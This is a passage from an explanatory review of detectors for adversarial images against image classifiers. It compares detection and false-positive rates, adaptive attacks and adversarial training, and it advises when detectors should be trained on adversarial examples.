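Detection rates were at least 97% throughout, but these caps are small. A cap of 0.5 allows a typical change of about 2.3 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10 and only a third of a level on a 224×224 photograph. Results were even worse with L∞ caps on CIFAR-10, where the second detector flagged 80% of clean images at 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255. It would have no practical use at the common cap of 8/255.

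For comparison, Bonnet and colleagues' SRNet caught most PGD images of about this size (0.33 on average) with 5% false positives. That is far fewer false positives than on ResNet-50 at a cap of 0.3, but about the same as on the ViT. The classifiers differ, and the SRNet figure is for attacks that targeted only the classifier.

On ordinary networks, the guarantee also covers a successful attack only if the local estimate of L is large enough, which was true of 63% to 83% of the attacks on the CIFAR-10 network. Checking this condition requires the clean original, which an operator looking at an incoming image doesn't have.

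An informed attacker should try to push the image as deep into the wrong class as the cap allows, so that the defender's search can't bring it back. The paper tested this with 100 steps of optimisation. On CIFAR-10 no attack escaped detection, although at the larger caps the detector also rejected most clean images. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of attempts fooled the classifier and escaped the simpler detector, and at most 0.9% escaped the other.

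Adversarial training of the classifier reduces the detector's false positives because it widens the margins of clean images. On CIFAR-10 at a cap of 0.5, it cut them from 92.7% to 29.8%. However, this means changing the classifier and training it on adversarial images, even though the detector still needs none. The detector is also slow because it has to attack every image it receives. The simpler version took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a V100 graphics processor, while a self-driving car has tens of milliseconds, according to the paper.

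### Whether to train on adversarial images

Whether to use adversarial training images depends mostly on how much the builder knows about the attacker and how much harm a false alarm would do. They are worth having if the images are large and the attacker will probably run a published attack on the classifier, because a detector trained on them can then catch small perturbations with few false alarms, which reconstruction error can't do.

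If the builder can't predict the attack, a detector trained only on clean images is a sensible second check, and a batch test can check whether one source is sending many adversarial images. Neither is much use against an informed attacker who needs only one image to get through. The Lipschitz-margin detector is the better choice against such an attacker, as long as the perturbations are tiny and someone can handle the clean images it rejects. Biometric login is a plausible use, because the system can ask a rejected user for a second form of identification.

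Anyone who trains a detector on adversarial images should also run a detector built only from clean images on the same tests, at the same false positive rate, because training on PGD images gave no consistent advantage in Granese and colleagues' comparison. If the trained detector does no better than the clean-only one on attack families left out of its training, any benefit from the adversarial images is limited to the attacks its builder already had.
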